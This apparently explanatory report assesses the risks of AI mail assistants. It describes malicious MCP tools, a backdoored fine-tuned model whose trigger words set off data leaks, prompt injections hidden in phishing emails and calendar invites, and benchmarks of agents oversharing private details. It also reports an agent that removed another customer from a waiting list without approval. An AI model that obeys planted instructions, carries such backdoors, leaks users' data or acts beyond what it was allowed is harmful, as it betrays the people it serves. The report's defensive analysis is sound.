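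The team also tested a commercial product, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It chose the malicious tool in 22 of 100 cases, with an average similarity of 0.77 when it did. Each case offered 20 tools, while the simulated users in training had only three to five honest ones. The attack on tool lists also weakened as the number of honest tools rose, so the lower rate may be due to the extra competition, a more careful model or both. A 22% rate is still high for a tool that stays installed, because each new request gives it another chance. But all these figures assume that the victim has already installed the tool.

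Jia and colleagues tested four detectors on 200 malicious tool descriptions and 200 honest ones. The malicious descriptions contained no obvious attack, and the detectors missed 97 to 100% of them. One detector designed for MCP missed them all.

The evidence on training is harder to interpret. Two methods that teach a model to resist injection reduced how often it chose the request-stealing tool from 43% to 8% and 10%. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the models becoming worse at using tools. The quality of the tool parameters did fall, but the share of correct tool choices hardly changed (18% before, 15% and 17% after), so that explanation fits only partly. The model also picked the right tool less than a fifth of the time even before this training, which makes it a poor proxy for Ana's assistant.

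The assistant's software could instead check the parameters for private text before each call. That would work well for a currency converter, which doesn't need any of Ana's mail, but less well for a tool that improves her replies, which needs the whole thread.

### A model trained to leak

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes an attack in which the tools work properly but the model is malicious. The attacker fine-tunes an open model for a particular profession and offers it for download. The victim runs it with one tool that retrieves stored information about the user and another that makes web requests. The model behaves normally until a user's request contains certain ordinary words, such as the name of a dementia drug in a model for carers. It then retrieves the user's details and sends them to the attacker's server in a web request that looks like a search.

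Zhang and Pei built such backdoors into three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The models retrieved the data and sent it out in 94.3 to 98.8% of requests that contained the trigger words. When the trigger had at least two words, the backdoor activated by mistake in no more than 0.3% of general requests. The models' scores on a standard chat benchmark fell by less than 1%, so a company that tried one out for a week could easily miss the backdoor.

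The researchers also estimated how much an attacker could collect over several turns by steering the conversation towards missing details. If the user always cooperates, the attacker would have 7.8 of ten personal details after five turns. If each turn has only a 50% chance that the user continues and the trigger stays in the conversation, the estimate falls to 2.6. Nobody measured this on real conversations, and the 94% figure comes from a sandbox with invented users.

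Ana would not face this attack through ChatGPT or Claude, because their providers run their own models. A company could face it if it downloads a specialised model to keep its mail in-house.

Zhang and Pei tested filters that examine search results, but these could not prevent the leak because the private data was in the outgoing request. They suggest, but have not tested, limiting which sites the agent can contact, checking outgoing requests for encoded data, and separating the tools that read memory from those that reach the network. The last measure is close to Willison's advice about the lethal trifecta.

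### When someone steals the supplier's access

An honest supplier can also expose users' data if it is breached. Users usually give an outside product access to an account by approving an *OAuth token*, a credential that works without the password. The supplier stores the token, and anyone who steals it can use it.

This happened to Drift, a chat product from the sales software company Salesloft. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers used stolen Drift tokens from 8 to 18 August 2025 to export customer records from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the records for passwords and access keys. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* puts the number of affected customers at up to 700. On 9 August, the attackers also read mail in a very small number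 of Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August.

The best-confirmed supplier breach of 2026 also started with an AI product. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites for other companies, used a tool from a small firm called Context.ai. Trend Micro traces the breach to password-stealing malware at Context.ai around February. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and decrypted the stored settings of a limited number of customers. Such settings can include passwords and access keys. Vercel disclosed the breach in April and closed the incident in October.

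Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* reports that the employee had given Context.ai "Allow All" permissions. Vercel believes the theft from Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users at many other organisations.

A flaw in a supplier's MCP server can expose its customers in a similar way. In *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, the security engineer Marc David (2026) describes how an attacker got into 56 customer projects at Mittwald, a German web host. Mittwald's MCP server let customers manage their hosting through an AI assistant, and a flaw in it let the attacker read the session tokens that kept them logged in.

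In all three breaches, the attackers used the access that customers had given to a supplier. The published accounts don't describe the language model as playing a part in any of them, and an ordinary calendar app with the same tokens would have carried the same risk. AI products do add to the problem, because an assistant is more useful when it can reach more accounts, which gives users a reason to approve broad access.

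### How the four views cope with a dishonest tool

If Ana strictly follows the advice to avoid the lethal trifecta, she can't add the converter to an assistant that reads her mail. A stranger wrote the converter's description, so it is untrusted content, and the parameters can carry data out. Combined with her private mail, these complete the trifecta before any malicious email arrives. Willison warned that MCP tools "can easily create that situation", and the protocol's maintainers agree that the risk depends on the whole session, not on a single tool.

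The advice doesn't protect Ana from her own mail connector. postmark-mcp had to handle outgoing email to work, and the theft didn't require any untrusted text in the model's context. The Proton Mail connector that withholds its sending tools from the model doesn't remove this risk either, because she still has to trust the connector's code.

Training the model to resist attacks can help only when the attack goes through the model. It may defeat a poisoned tool description, and Sonnet 4.6 avoided the malicious tool in most of the ContextLeak cases. It does not stop a tool's code from adding a blind copy to an email later, or a thief from taking a token from a supplier. Nor does it help if the model itself has a backdoor, because the attacker controlled the training.

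Information-flow control should be better at stopping a tool that requests more data than it needs. The software could treat the converter's maker as not authorized to read Ana's mail, and block any call to the converter that contains text from her mail, however reasonable the tool's description sounds. The same check should catch the backdoored model's disguised search if the developer counts a search as sending data. Neither Jia and colleagues nor Zhang and Pei tested such a system, so these expectations are based only on its design.

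Flow control still has two gaps here. CaMeL keeps emails away from the model that plans the task, but that model needs descriptions of the tools, and these can be poisoned. Once the software has allowed a tool to receive an email, the labels no longer restrict what the tool does with it. For example, the policy would have approved each call to postmark-mcp.

The most useful approach to stolen tokens is to manage the assistant like a privileged employee, because this limits what each token can access and ensures someone is ready to cancel it. Larsen and colleagues note that the thieves could read only the Google accounts that were connected to Drift, and that the logs survived even though the thieves deleted their queries. But those logs mainly helped companies find out what they had lost.

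### Registries, signatures and pinned versions

Ana will probably look for a converter in a public registry, where a listing may seem like an endorsement. OX Security examined 15,465 listed servers in five registries and found no vetting in any of them, as it reports in *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026). The servers used 5,095 different hostnames, of which 2.3% no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. Anyone who registered one would receive requests from every assistant that still had the old server in its settings.

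OX, which sells security software, counted neglected servers, not malicious ones. Its finding that 15.6% of hostnames were outside the United States is not evidence of danger either, especially to a customer in Europe. OX's more important point is that a server running on its maker's computer may use different code from the published code that a reviewer can read.

Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a tool is safe. In The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), the security firm Apiiro describes fake tools for cryptocurrency traders on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the projects, 1,222 looked fake. One of the attackers' projects came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might make. When a user's agent started one of these servers, the malware ran before the agent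 had called any tool, so refusing a tool call would not have prevented it. The attackers' wallets had received about $49,900 by mid-November, though some of that may not have come from victims.

A *signature* lets a user check who published a program and whether anyone has altered it since. *Pinning* makes the assistant accept only a particular version of a tool, for instance by checking a digital fingerprint of its code or description. Invariant Labs recommends pinning and OX recommends signing. Neither measured how many attacks its recommendation would prevent, but the real cases give some indication.

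| Control | postmark-mcp | Fake cryptocurrency servers | Drift and Context.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before listing | Would have passed 15 honest versions | No effect, since users took the code straight from GitHub | No effect on a later theft |
| Signature | Could show that Postmark was not the publisher, but not that the developer had turned dishonest | Could show that the exchanges were not the publishers | No effect |
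| Pinned version | Protects people who stay on an earlier version | No protection, since the first version was malicious | No effect |
| Narrow permissions | Little effect, because sending mail was its job | Would help if the server ran in a sandbox | Limit what a stolen token opens |

Pinning a tool to an old version also means missing later security fixes, and the protocol's own software has needed some. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports on one flaw in the standard toolkit for Python programs, which newer releases fix. The July revision of the Model Context Protocol forbids assistants to reuse credentials from one login service with another. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

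Narrow permissions are the precaution with the best support from the real cases, though two breaches are weak evidence. The Drift email tokens gave access only to the connected accounts, while the "Allow All" token at Context.ai led to the takeover of an employee's account and then to a company's internal systems. But MCP's maintainers report that only about 17% of users turn on the read-only mode of GitHub's MCP server, so developers would have to make narrow access the default for most people to use it.

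### Can a stranger's tool work beside a mailbox?

Nobody has published a good estimate of how many tools in the public registries are malicious. Researchers could draw a random sample, install each tool on a system with a mailbox of invented emails, and record all the data it sends out. They would need to monitor each tool for months, through many updates, because postmark-mcp would have passed a shorter test.

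The same set-up could show how well the controls work. The researchers would add tools that leak in known ways, through their descriptions, parameters or code, and count how many leaks each control stopped and how many legitimate tools it broke. The people writing the malicious tools should know how the controls work, since a real attacker can find out. If a server runs on its maker's computer, the test would also need proof that the reviewed code is the code running there.

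If sandboxes and parameter checks stopped nearly all leaks and most legitimate tools still worked, a company could reasonably allow tools from unknown suppliers alongside its mail. But if tools that handle mail could still leak it through permitted routes, as postmark-mcp did, the company should take those tools only from suppliers it would trust with the mailbox itself. Its existing mail host might be one such supplier, because using the host's connector gives no new party access to the mail.

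Ana can use her converter without waiting for such a study. It needs only an amount and two currencies, so she can run it in a separate session with no connection to her mail and type in the price herself.

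## What has gone wrong in practice, with and without an attacker

The breaches at Salesloft and Vercel did real damage, but the thieves used stolen credentials and didn't have to fool a language model. Outside researchers' demonstrations, confirmed cases of an email or invitation making an assistant act against its user are much harder to find. Security companies have been searching real mail and the public web for such attacks since at least 2025. Privacy researchers worry more that an assistant nobody has attacked can send private information to the wrong person because it seemed relevant to a reply. It is therefore unclear how much harm has occurred and whether attackers cause most of it.

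### Instructions hidden in real email

Until the autumn of 2026, most of the hidden text that researchers found in malicious email was meant for spam filters, not assistants. On 6 September 2025, someone sent a fake Booking.com invoice with invisible instructions for any "LLM" to classify the email as benign, according to SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*. In the spring of 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of the email security company Sublime described messages with hidden text that contained no instructions. One hid the text of an old Adidas newsletter under a fake warning about cloud storage, and another hid a passage from a romance novel. The senders apparently hoped that the hidden text would make the emails look similar to harmless ones to a classifier.

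Wescott told IT Brew that he had seen a few dozen unique cases in one week, but added, "We did not see it work." He and Bertiger said that injections of the "ignore previous instructions" type made up less than 1%, but did not say of what total, and called attacks on mailbox agents mostly proof of concept. In June, their colleagues Scholten and Filar wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (2026) that almost all the injections they were seeing were attempts to fool AI security tools. Sublime sells protection against prompt injection, so its researchers had no commercial reason to play down the threat to assistants.

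Microsoft (2026) found something similar on a much larger scale. Its researchers searched customers' email for *tag characters*, a mostly obsolete set of invisible characters that a language model can read as ordinary letters. Between 8 and 9 February, the number of matching messages rose from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million, and stayed high on weekdays for about three months. The researchers found no instructions to an assistant in the sample they examined, though the surge had looked like a huge wave of prompt injection. The senders were advertising dubious business loans and had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that filters would not recognise them.

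In October, two security companies reported emails that targeted assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that Barracuda analysed. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. It carried a password-protected attachment that exposed the recipient to malware or credential theft, and hidden text that could make an assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and Mascellino reports no case in which an assistant followed the hidden instructions.

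Sublime observed the other campaign on 22 October. In *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, Trent (2026) says the emails contained false invoices for about $88,000, mostly addressed to financial controllers. The senders posed as the founder or chief executive of the recipient's own company, invented an earlier email thread and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also added an instruction for email agents in tiny white text, encoded in the same tag characters that Microsoft had been looking for in February.

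Apart from the hidden text, this was an ordinary fraud. Smalley (2026) reports in *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* that in August Microsoft had found more than a million emails that used a fake chief executive, a fake supplier and a fake thread to request payments of nearly $50,000. A criminal who already sends such emails can add a hidden instruction with almost no extra effort. If no assistant reads the email, the fraud is still as likely as usual to fool a person.

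### Injection by subscription

Criminals can also buy tools that write the hidden text for them. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in the summer of 2026, describes tools on closed criminal forums that produce emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. Subscriptions start at around $150 a month.

The calendar tool disguises its instructions as a meeting agenda. In Proofpoint's example, the invitation appears in the victim's calendar before they accept it, as in the attacks on Gemini. The instructions tell the assistant to upload financial data to a site the attacker controls and then delete the prompt, which would remove much of the evidence. The PDF tool hides its instruction in an ordinary confidentiality agreement. A service that runs files through many virus scanners found nothing wrong with the PDF, because it contained nothing malicious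 apart from the instruction. Proofpoint doubts that an assistant would always read the part of the file where the instruction is hidden.

The company calls the tools experimental and reports no thefts that used them. It suspects that criminals have been slow to adopt prompt injection because deceiving people still works so well. If that is right, the low number of attacks is weak evidence of how well assistants resist them. The number could rise quickly once enough finance departments let an assistant handle invoices.

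### What scans of the web found

Outside researchers can search the public web for planted text that browsing agents encounter, though they can't search other people's mailboxes. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of prompt injection. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

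About 81% of these injections came from the sites' own operators. Many were trying to protect their content from AI systems, identify bots or improve their own reputation, rather than steal a visitor's email. To test whether the injections worked, the team ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, such as headings and tags, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

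Google searched several monthly versions of the same archive, each with two to three billion pages. It used stock phrases to find candidates, had Gemini classify them and then checked the results by hand. Most of what it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business or requests that AI agents stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and at least one looked like an experiment. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, although Google doesn't say how many pages that was. Google did not measure whether any attacks succeeded.

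The security company Forcepoint published the results of its own search in the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, intended for agents that can make payments. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling.

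All three searches relied on typical phrases, so they would mostly find clumsy attacks. They would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which never mentioned an AI. An attacker who wants one company's contracts also has no reason to put the instructions on a public page.

### How much "no known exploitation" is worth

Microsoft, Google and the researchers who found the flaws in Copilot and Gemini generally said that they knew of no real victims. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attack. Let *q* be the probability, before looking at the evidence, that criminals used a particular flaw, and *d* the chance that someone would have detected this. If nobody detected anything, the probability that criminals used the flaw is

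$$\frac{q(1-d)}{1-qd}$$

Suppose *q* is 20%. If the provider would have noticed nine attacks in ten, its silence lowers the probability to about 2%. If it would have noticed only one in ten, the probability is still 18%.

For many of these attacks, *d* is probably low. In a large company, Copilot reads mail, writes summaries and displays images thousands of times a day, and a leak can consist of those same steps. The victim sees a normal answer, and the company's access log shows that the assistant opened files its user was allowed to open. If the attack makes the assistant give a false answer instead, no data leaves the company.

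Investigators may also blame the wrong cause. If a financial controller pays one of the $88,000 invoices, the bank and the police will record it as invoice fraud. To learn that the assistant had described the invoice as urgent and genuine, they would have to recover its summary from that morning, and few would think to look for it.

Still, the lack of known victims is good evidence against a large wave of attacks, though poor evidence against a few careful ones. Providers can sometimes check for victims, as Microsoft could with EchoLeak. A planted email stays in the mailbox unless someone deletes it, so a provider can search for the same pattern after researchers reveal it. Thieves also usually use what they steal, for example by selling it, demanding a ransom or logging in with a password they found. If criminals had robbed thousands of companies through their assistants, investigators would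 probably have traced some of those cases back to the assistants.

### A colleague's appointment

Now suppose nobody attacks Ana. She asks her assistant to reply to Norwick and suggest a time when she and Clara, the production manager, can attend. The assistant checks the shared calendar and writes, "Tuesday won't work because Clara is at the oncology clinic, but we are both free on Wednesday." The message is true and the assistant did what Ana asked, but it also revealed to a supplier that her colleague may have cancer.

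The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of *contextual integrity* explains what is wrong with this. People share information in settings that have norms about who may receive it and on what terms, and a privacy violation is a flow of information that breaks those norms. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of leaks in conversations between agents, gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a doctor but would not expect a bank's loan officer to have.

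Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, which Nissenbaum calls the *transmission principle*. Clara put the appointment in the calendar so that her colleagues could plan around it. Ana's knowing about it fits that purpose, but Norwick's doesn't. It is appropriate for Norwick to learn that Clara is busy on Tuesday, even though that comes from the same entry.

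So a list of secret items is not enough to prevent the mistake, because the same fact can be acceptable in one message and harmful in another. Permissions don't prevent it either, because Ana is allowed to read the calendar and she chose Norwick as the recipient. Lahjouji and Colaco write that the theory provides the vocabulary for asking whether an agent that is technically permitted to share something should share it.

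Flow control can help if the software passes on only what the message needs. In the CaMeL program for Ana's earlier request, the calendar tool returned a free slot and the program put it into a fixed sentence, so Clara's appointment could not appear in the message. But when a model writes the whole reply from everything it has read, the software must either block all text derived from the calendar or rely on the model to leave out the clinic.

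### Tests without an attacker

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) measured how often agents make this kind of mistake. It gave 15 agents 117 everyday tasks, such as telling a colleague which office supplies were on a shopping list that also contained personal items. In each task, the agent could see both the items its message had to include and the items it had to leave out. Software and a language model checked each message, and two people who independently rated a tenth of the benchmark largely agreed with the results.

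On average, the agents disclosed something inappropriate in 67.9% of scenarios. The table shows some of the better-known models.

| Model | Included everything required | Disclosed something inappropriate | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% | 46.2% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 52.1% | 60.7% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.1% | 82.9% | 2.6% |
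| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at completing the task and the worst at withholding what it should have left out, as one would expect of an agent that sends nearly everything it finds. Opus 4.7 shows that an agent can be both useful and discreet. An agent can also avoid leaks by refusing to work, so Goel and Gurevych calculated a second rate that counts only the scenarios the agent attempted, which raises Sonnet 4.6's rate from 46.2% to 54.5%.

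An automated search generated the scenarios by altering ordinary requests, and it favoured versions in which other models completed the task and leaked something. Goel and Gurevych therefore use these percentages to compare agents, not to estimate how often a real assistant would embarrass its user. They also tried three simple countermeasures, which reduced leaks in attempted tasks by 33 to 36 percentage points and made the agents' messages more complete.

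*AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October on 936 tasks. The agents used MCP tools to work in 11 applications, including email, documents and calendars. In one example, a personnel officer asked an agent running GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate. The agent found a sensitive background check and needlessly included it in the message to the hiring manager.

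Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the lowest leakage rate, at 32.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software had the highest, at 94.4%. The same model's rate could vary by more than ten percentage points depending on the software around it. In Gray Swan's July benchmark, a single planted instruction worked on Opus 5 only 0.2% of the time. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but a model can evidently be very good at ignoring planted instructions and still tell people things they shouldn't know.

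Guo and colleagues also chose difficult cases. They rewrote the requests to make oversharing more likely, for instance by asking for a briefing that would make sense on its own, but never asked for the private information itself. To decide what counted as private, a language model judged each item from three points of view, ranging from very protective to relaxed, and the team kept only the items on which all three agreed. That should remove most of the debatable items, though one model playing three roles isn't the same as three people judging them.

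The agents leaked some kinds of information far more often than others. On average, they disclosed credit card details in 17.1% of cases and US social security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. Models seem to recognise a secret more easily when it has a familiar format, and a clinic appointment looks much like any other calendar entry. The agents also leaked more from calendars than from any other source.

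Running each task five times raised the leakage rates by only 4 to 19 percentage points. If every run had been an independent draw, a model with a 32.5% rate would have leaked at least once in about 86% of tasks. The mistakes therefore depend heavily on the task, so a company that tests its own common requests should find many of the leaks in advance.

*CI-Work* (2026), an earlier test of office agents, found violation rates from 15.8% to 50.9% across nine mostly older models. The models generally leaked less to outsiders than to colleagues, and more to people above the user in the hierarchy than to people below. This suggests that Ana's reply to Norwick may be safer than a message inside her company, and that she might have more reason to check what the assistant tells her director.

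### Confirmed accidents

A programming error, rather than a mistake by the model, caused the best-documented accident with a mail assistant. Companies can label an email as confidential and set a rule that stops Copilot from processing it. In early 2026, a bug made Copilot Chat process such emails anyway if they were in the Drafts or Sent folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that Microsoft identified the problem on 21 January and began releasing a fix in February. The bug did not affect inboxes, but a sent message can contain the whole thread, including what the other person wrote. DIGIT quotes Microsoft as saying that it had deployed the fix worldwide for business customers.

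Reports differ on how serious this was. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an entry in a public incident database with an AI-generated summary, says it led to privacy breaches. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* says Microsoft considered it a "non-issue". Copilot was summarising messages in the user's own folders, which the user could already open. On Nissenbaum's account, a summary that only the user sees probably doesn't violate privacy, but pasting it into shared meeting notes might. The bug also shows that a confidentiality label protects an email only if the software checks it.

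Accidental deletion is better documented for programming agents than for mail assistants. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined reports of it among programming agents, and a mail assistant with permission to delete could fail in the same way. If Ana asks it to clear out old newsletters, it might search slightly too broadly and also delete Norwick's monthly price list. She can probably recover the messages if the assistant only moved them to the trash and she notices in time.

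### Which risk is larger?

The evidence about attackers comes from the real world, but almost all of it is of attempted attacks. The evidence about accidental disclosure comes from simulated offices, where agents leaked information about invented people in scenarios that researchers chose because agents found them hard. Neither shows how much harm real users have suffered.

Attacks are the larger risk for a given user if

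$$n_a\,p_a\,c_a > n_m\,p_m\,c_m$$

where *n*<sub>a</sub> is the number of planted messages the assistant reads in a year, *p*<sub>a</sub> the share that succeed and *c*<sub>a</sub> the average cost of a success. On the other side, *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of messages the assistant writes, *p*<sub>m</sub> the share that disclose something inappropriate and *c*<sub>m</sub> the average cost of such a disclosure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Ana's assistant writes 2,000 messages a year and 1% of them say too much. That makes 20 disclosures. If it also reads ten planted emails and obeys 1% of them, she can expect one successful attack every ten years. The attack would have to cost 200 times as much as the average disclosure to be the greater risk. A stolen set of contracts could easily cost that much more than an unnecessary remark about a holiday, though perhaps not more than the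 remark about Clara.

Accidental disclosures are probably far more common now than successful attacks, because assistants write ordinary messages every day and few planted instructions are circulating. The number of planted emails could rise within months if the tools that Proofpoint found become popular. The worst attacks probably do more harm than the worst accidents, because an attacker chooses the most valuable data and can reuse a working email against many companies.

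Better data could settle much of this. To measure accidents, a company could take a random sample of messages its assistants wrote and ask reviewers, including some of the people mentioned, whether each recipient should have had the information. The reviewers would also need to see messages employees wrote, without knowing which are which, because people overshare too, and an assistant adds to the risk only if it does so more often or more seriously.

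To measure attacks, providers could search their stored logs for the same pattern after each newly discovered flaw. They could then publish how many months of logs they had, how many accounts they checked and what they found, instead of stating only that they know of no victims. That would give outsiders some idea of *d*. Companies could also put decoy passwords in a large number of mailboxes and nowhere else. Any attempt to log in with one would reveal a theft that had looked like normal use, although investigators would still have to find out whether the assistant or something else had leaked the password.

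If nobody touched the decoys in tens of thousands of mailboxes for a year, while reviewers regularly found disclosures like the one about Clara, companies should put most of their effort into controlling what assistants tell legitimate recipients. If thieves used even a few dozen decoys and the logs led back to planted emails, security companies would be right to give attackers the priority they do now.

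## How practitioners assess a deployment

Nobody has good figures for how often assistants leak data or follow strangers' instructions in real offices, but companies still have to decide whether to connect one to their mail. Suppose the managers of Norwick, Ana's supplier, want to give all 1,000 staff an assistant that can search mail, calendars and files, and send replies. Norwick's security team first has to work out what could go wrong, how likely that is and what preventing it would take.

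The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies suggest first asking whether the task needs an agent at all. Sometimes a company can drop a process that isn't worth much. Norwick's staff do need to answer customers, so the team goes ahead.

### What it reads, who can write to it and how data can leave

The team starts with three lists.

| Question | Obvious entries | Entries that are easy to miss |
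|---|---|---|
| What can the assistant read? | Mail, calendars, shared files, customer records | Files open to all staff by mistake, notes in memory, earlier parts of the conversation |
| Who can write text that it reads? | Customers, suppliers, colleagues, anyone with an employee's address | Makers of tools, people whose words a colleague forwards, anyone who can send a link that fills in a request |
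| How can data leave? | Email, invitations, shared documents | Addresses of images and links, web searches, tool parameters, files the assistant creates |

The list of ways data can leave is the hardest to complete, because some of them look like part of the product. VentureBeat describes an attack on Claude Cowork that PromptArmor found within days of the product's launch. A planted file made the assistant send the user's confidential files through Anthropic's own web service, which the sandbox allowed it to contact. A team that listed only unfamiliar domains would have missed this route.

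The lists should record what the assistant can do with each account, as well as what it can reach. The Australian Signals Directorate cites an email assistant that can write to any inbox as an example of excessive permission. It also describes a purchasing agent with access to a company's finance system, email and contracts. The company checks these permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments, while these actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal work. Norwick therefore has to update its lists whenever it adds a tool or the provider adds a feature, as Microsoft did when it let Copilot create files.

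### Who would attack, and how

The lists show which attacks are possible, but not who would want to carry them out. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) considered attackers such as a boss or spouse who wants to know where someone is, a burglar who wants a window open, a marketer, a prying colleague and an obsessive fan. Many of these people already know the victim, so a calendar that shows invitations only from known senders would still show theirs.

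Norwick would list different threats. An invoice fraudster wants a payment, knows little about the company and sends the same email to thousands of others. A competitor wants the price list and may spend weeks testing attacks on its own copy of the assistant. An employee like Ben can put text in internal documents, which a filter for outside mail never examines. An honest tool supplier may later suffer a breach.

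The team also has to plan for harm that no attacker causes. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported that an agent had removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user had not approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it.

A team can take its vocabulary from the draft taxonomy of attacks that NIST (2026) published on 9 November, though the taxonomy doesn't settle whether Norwick should proceed. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and by the stage of a system's life at which they happen. The new edition concentrates on agents. NIST is taking comments until 18 December and wants later practice guides to use the taxonomy as a common language.

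### OWASP's two lists

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend checking a threat model against public catalogues, including those of OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of software security risks. OWASP has one list for applications that use language models and another for agents.

The 2026 list for language models came out in August. According to SC Media, it begins with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means giving a system more power to act than it should have. The other seven categories include supply chain risks, poisoned data and misinformation.

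The first category in OWASP's December 2025 list for agents is "agent goal hijack", which OWASP (2025) illustrates with hidden prompts that turned copilots into "silent exfiltration engines". FINOS, an open-source group for the finance industry, names this and five other categories on its page *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. All six fit attacks on mail assistants or similar agents.

| Category | A matching case |
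|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak's email, which made Copilot collect private data |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | postmark-mcp, which copied outgoing mail to its developer |
| Unexpected code execution | ReLeak's escape from Copilot's code sandbox |
| Memory and context poisoning | CoSnitch's instructions in Copilot's memory |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | A summary of job applicants that one agent passed to another as if it were an instruction |
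| Human-agent trust exploitation | Hidden text meant to make an assistant describe a phishing email as legitimate |

A team that goes through OWASP's categories one by one is less likely to overlook a kind of attack. The order of the list is much less useful for setting priorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time, although there are relatively few recorded cases. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, OWASP also analysed 7,714 real incidents for the 2026 edition, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. TechFeed says the practitioners' vote makes up about 75% of the ranking and the incidents 25%.

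The practitioners' vote and the incident data sometimes disagreed. OWASP said it learned more from these disagreements than from the agreements, according to the security company Invicti (2026). Some disagreement is likely even if both methods are sound, since practitioners can worry about an attack before it becomes common. Neither method produces a probability, so prompt injection's first place on the list doesn't mean it is the most likely thing to go wrong at Norwick.

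### Guidance that is still unfinished

American companies often choose security measures from NIST's SP 800-53, a large catalogue of controls such as access limits and audit logs. NIST is writing *overlays*, which are versions of the catalogue for particular uses of AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes plans for separate overlays for assistants, single agents and groups of agents. (NIST now writes "super intelligence" for AI because of an executive order of 29 September.) By late October 2026, NIST had released only a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. The outline covers systems that forecast or classify, so it is of little help in assessing a model that has access to a mailbox.

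Norwick can use the existing catalogue in the meantime. Reddy and Gujral did this for EchoLeak by matching each step of the attack to a control that should have applied. Copilot's retrieval of a stranger's email during an internal query falls under least privilege. The link and the image that carried data out fall under information-flow enforcement and boundary protection, and the instruction to hide the source falls under audit records. The old categories still fit, but the exercise doesn't show how to apply them to a model that reads everything as one sequence, which a company would want from an overlay.

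There is also no settled way to measure the security of agents. In January 2026, CAISI (2026), the centre at NIST that works on AI standards, published a request for information on how to measure and improve it.

### Testing the whole product

The team's next step is to attack the assistant itself, with the connectors, filters and settings that Norwick will use.

Before testing anything, the team can ask the vendor for attack success rates for each type of use and for repeated attempts, as VentureBeat advises. VentureBeat also advises buyers to treat missing figures as part of the risk. It recommends an independent red-team test before deployment, and suggests comparing the vendor's claims with independent results for 30 days before expanding the deployment.

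For its own test, Norwick could create mailboxes with invented customers and decoy secrets, and let the testers send email, invitations and shared files as each adversary would. They should be able to practise on a copy and revise what fails. Three kinds of test would answer different questions:

- Planted messages show how often the assistant obeys a stranger.
- Direct requests to send a decoy out by each listed exit show whether the software blocks the exit when the model cooperates.
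- Ordinary requests with no attack show what the assistant tells people who shouldn't know it.

The direct requests take little effort and are probably the most informative of these tests, because the result doesn't depend on finding the right wording. If a tester's direct request produces an image that carries decoy data to an outside server, the team should assume that an attacker will eventually get the model to produce one too.

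The planted messages need large numbers. Suppose the true success rate is 0.2% and attempts are independent. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is

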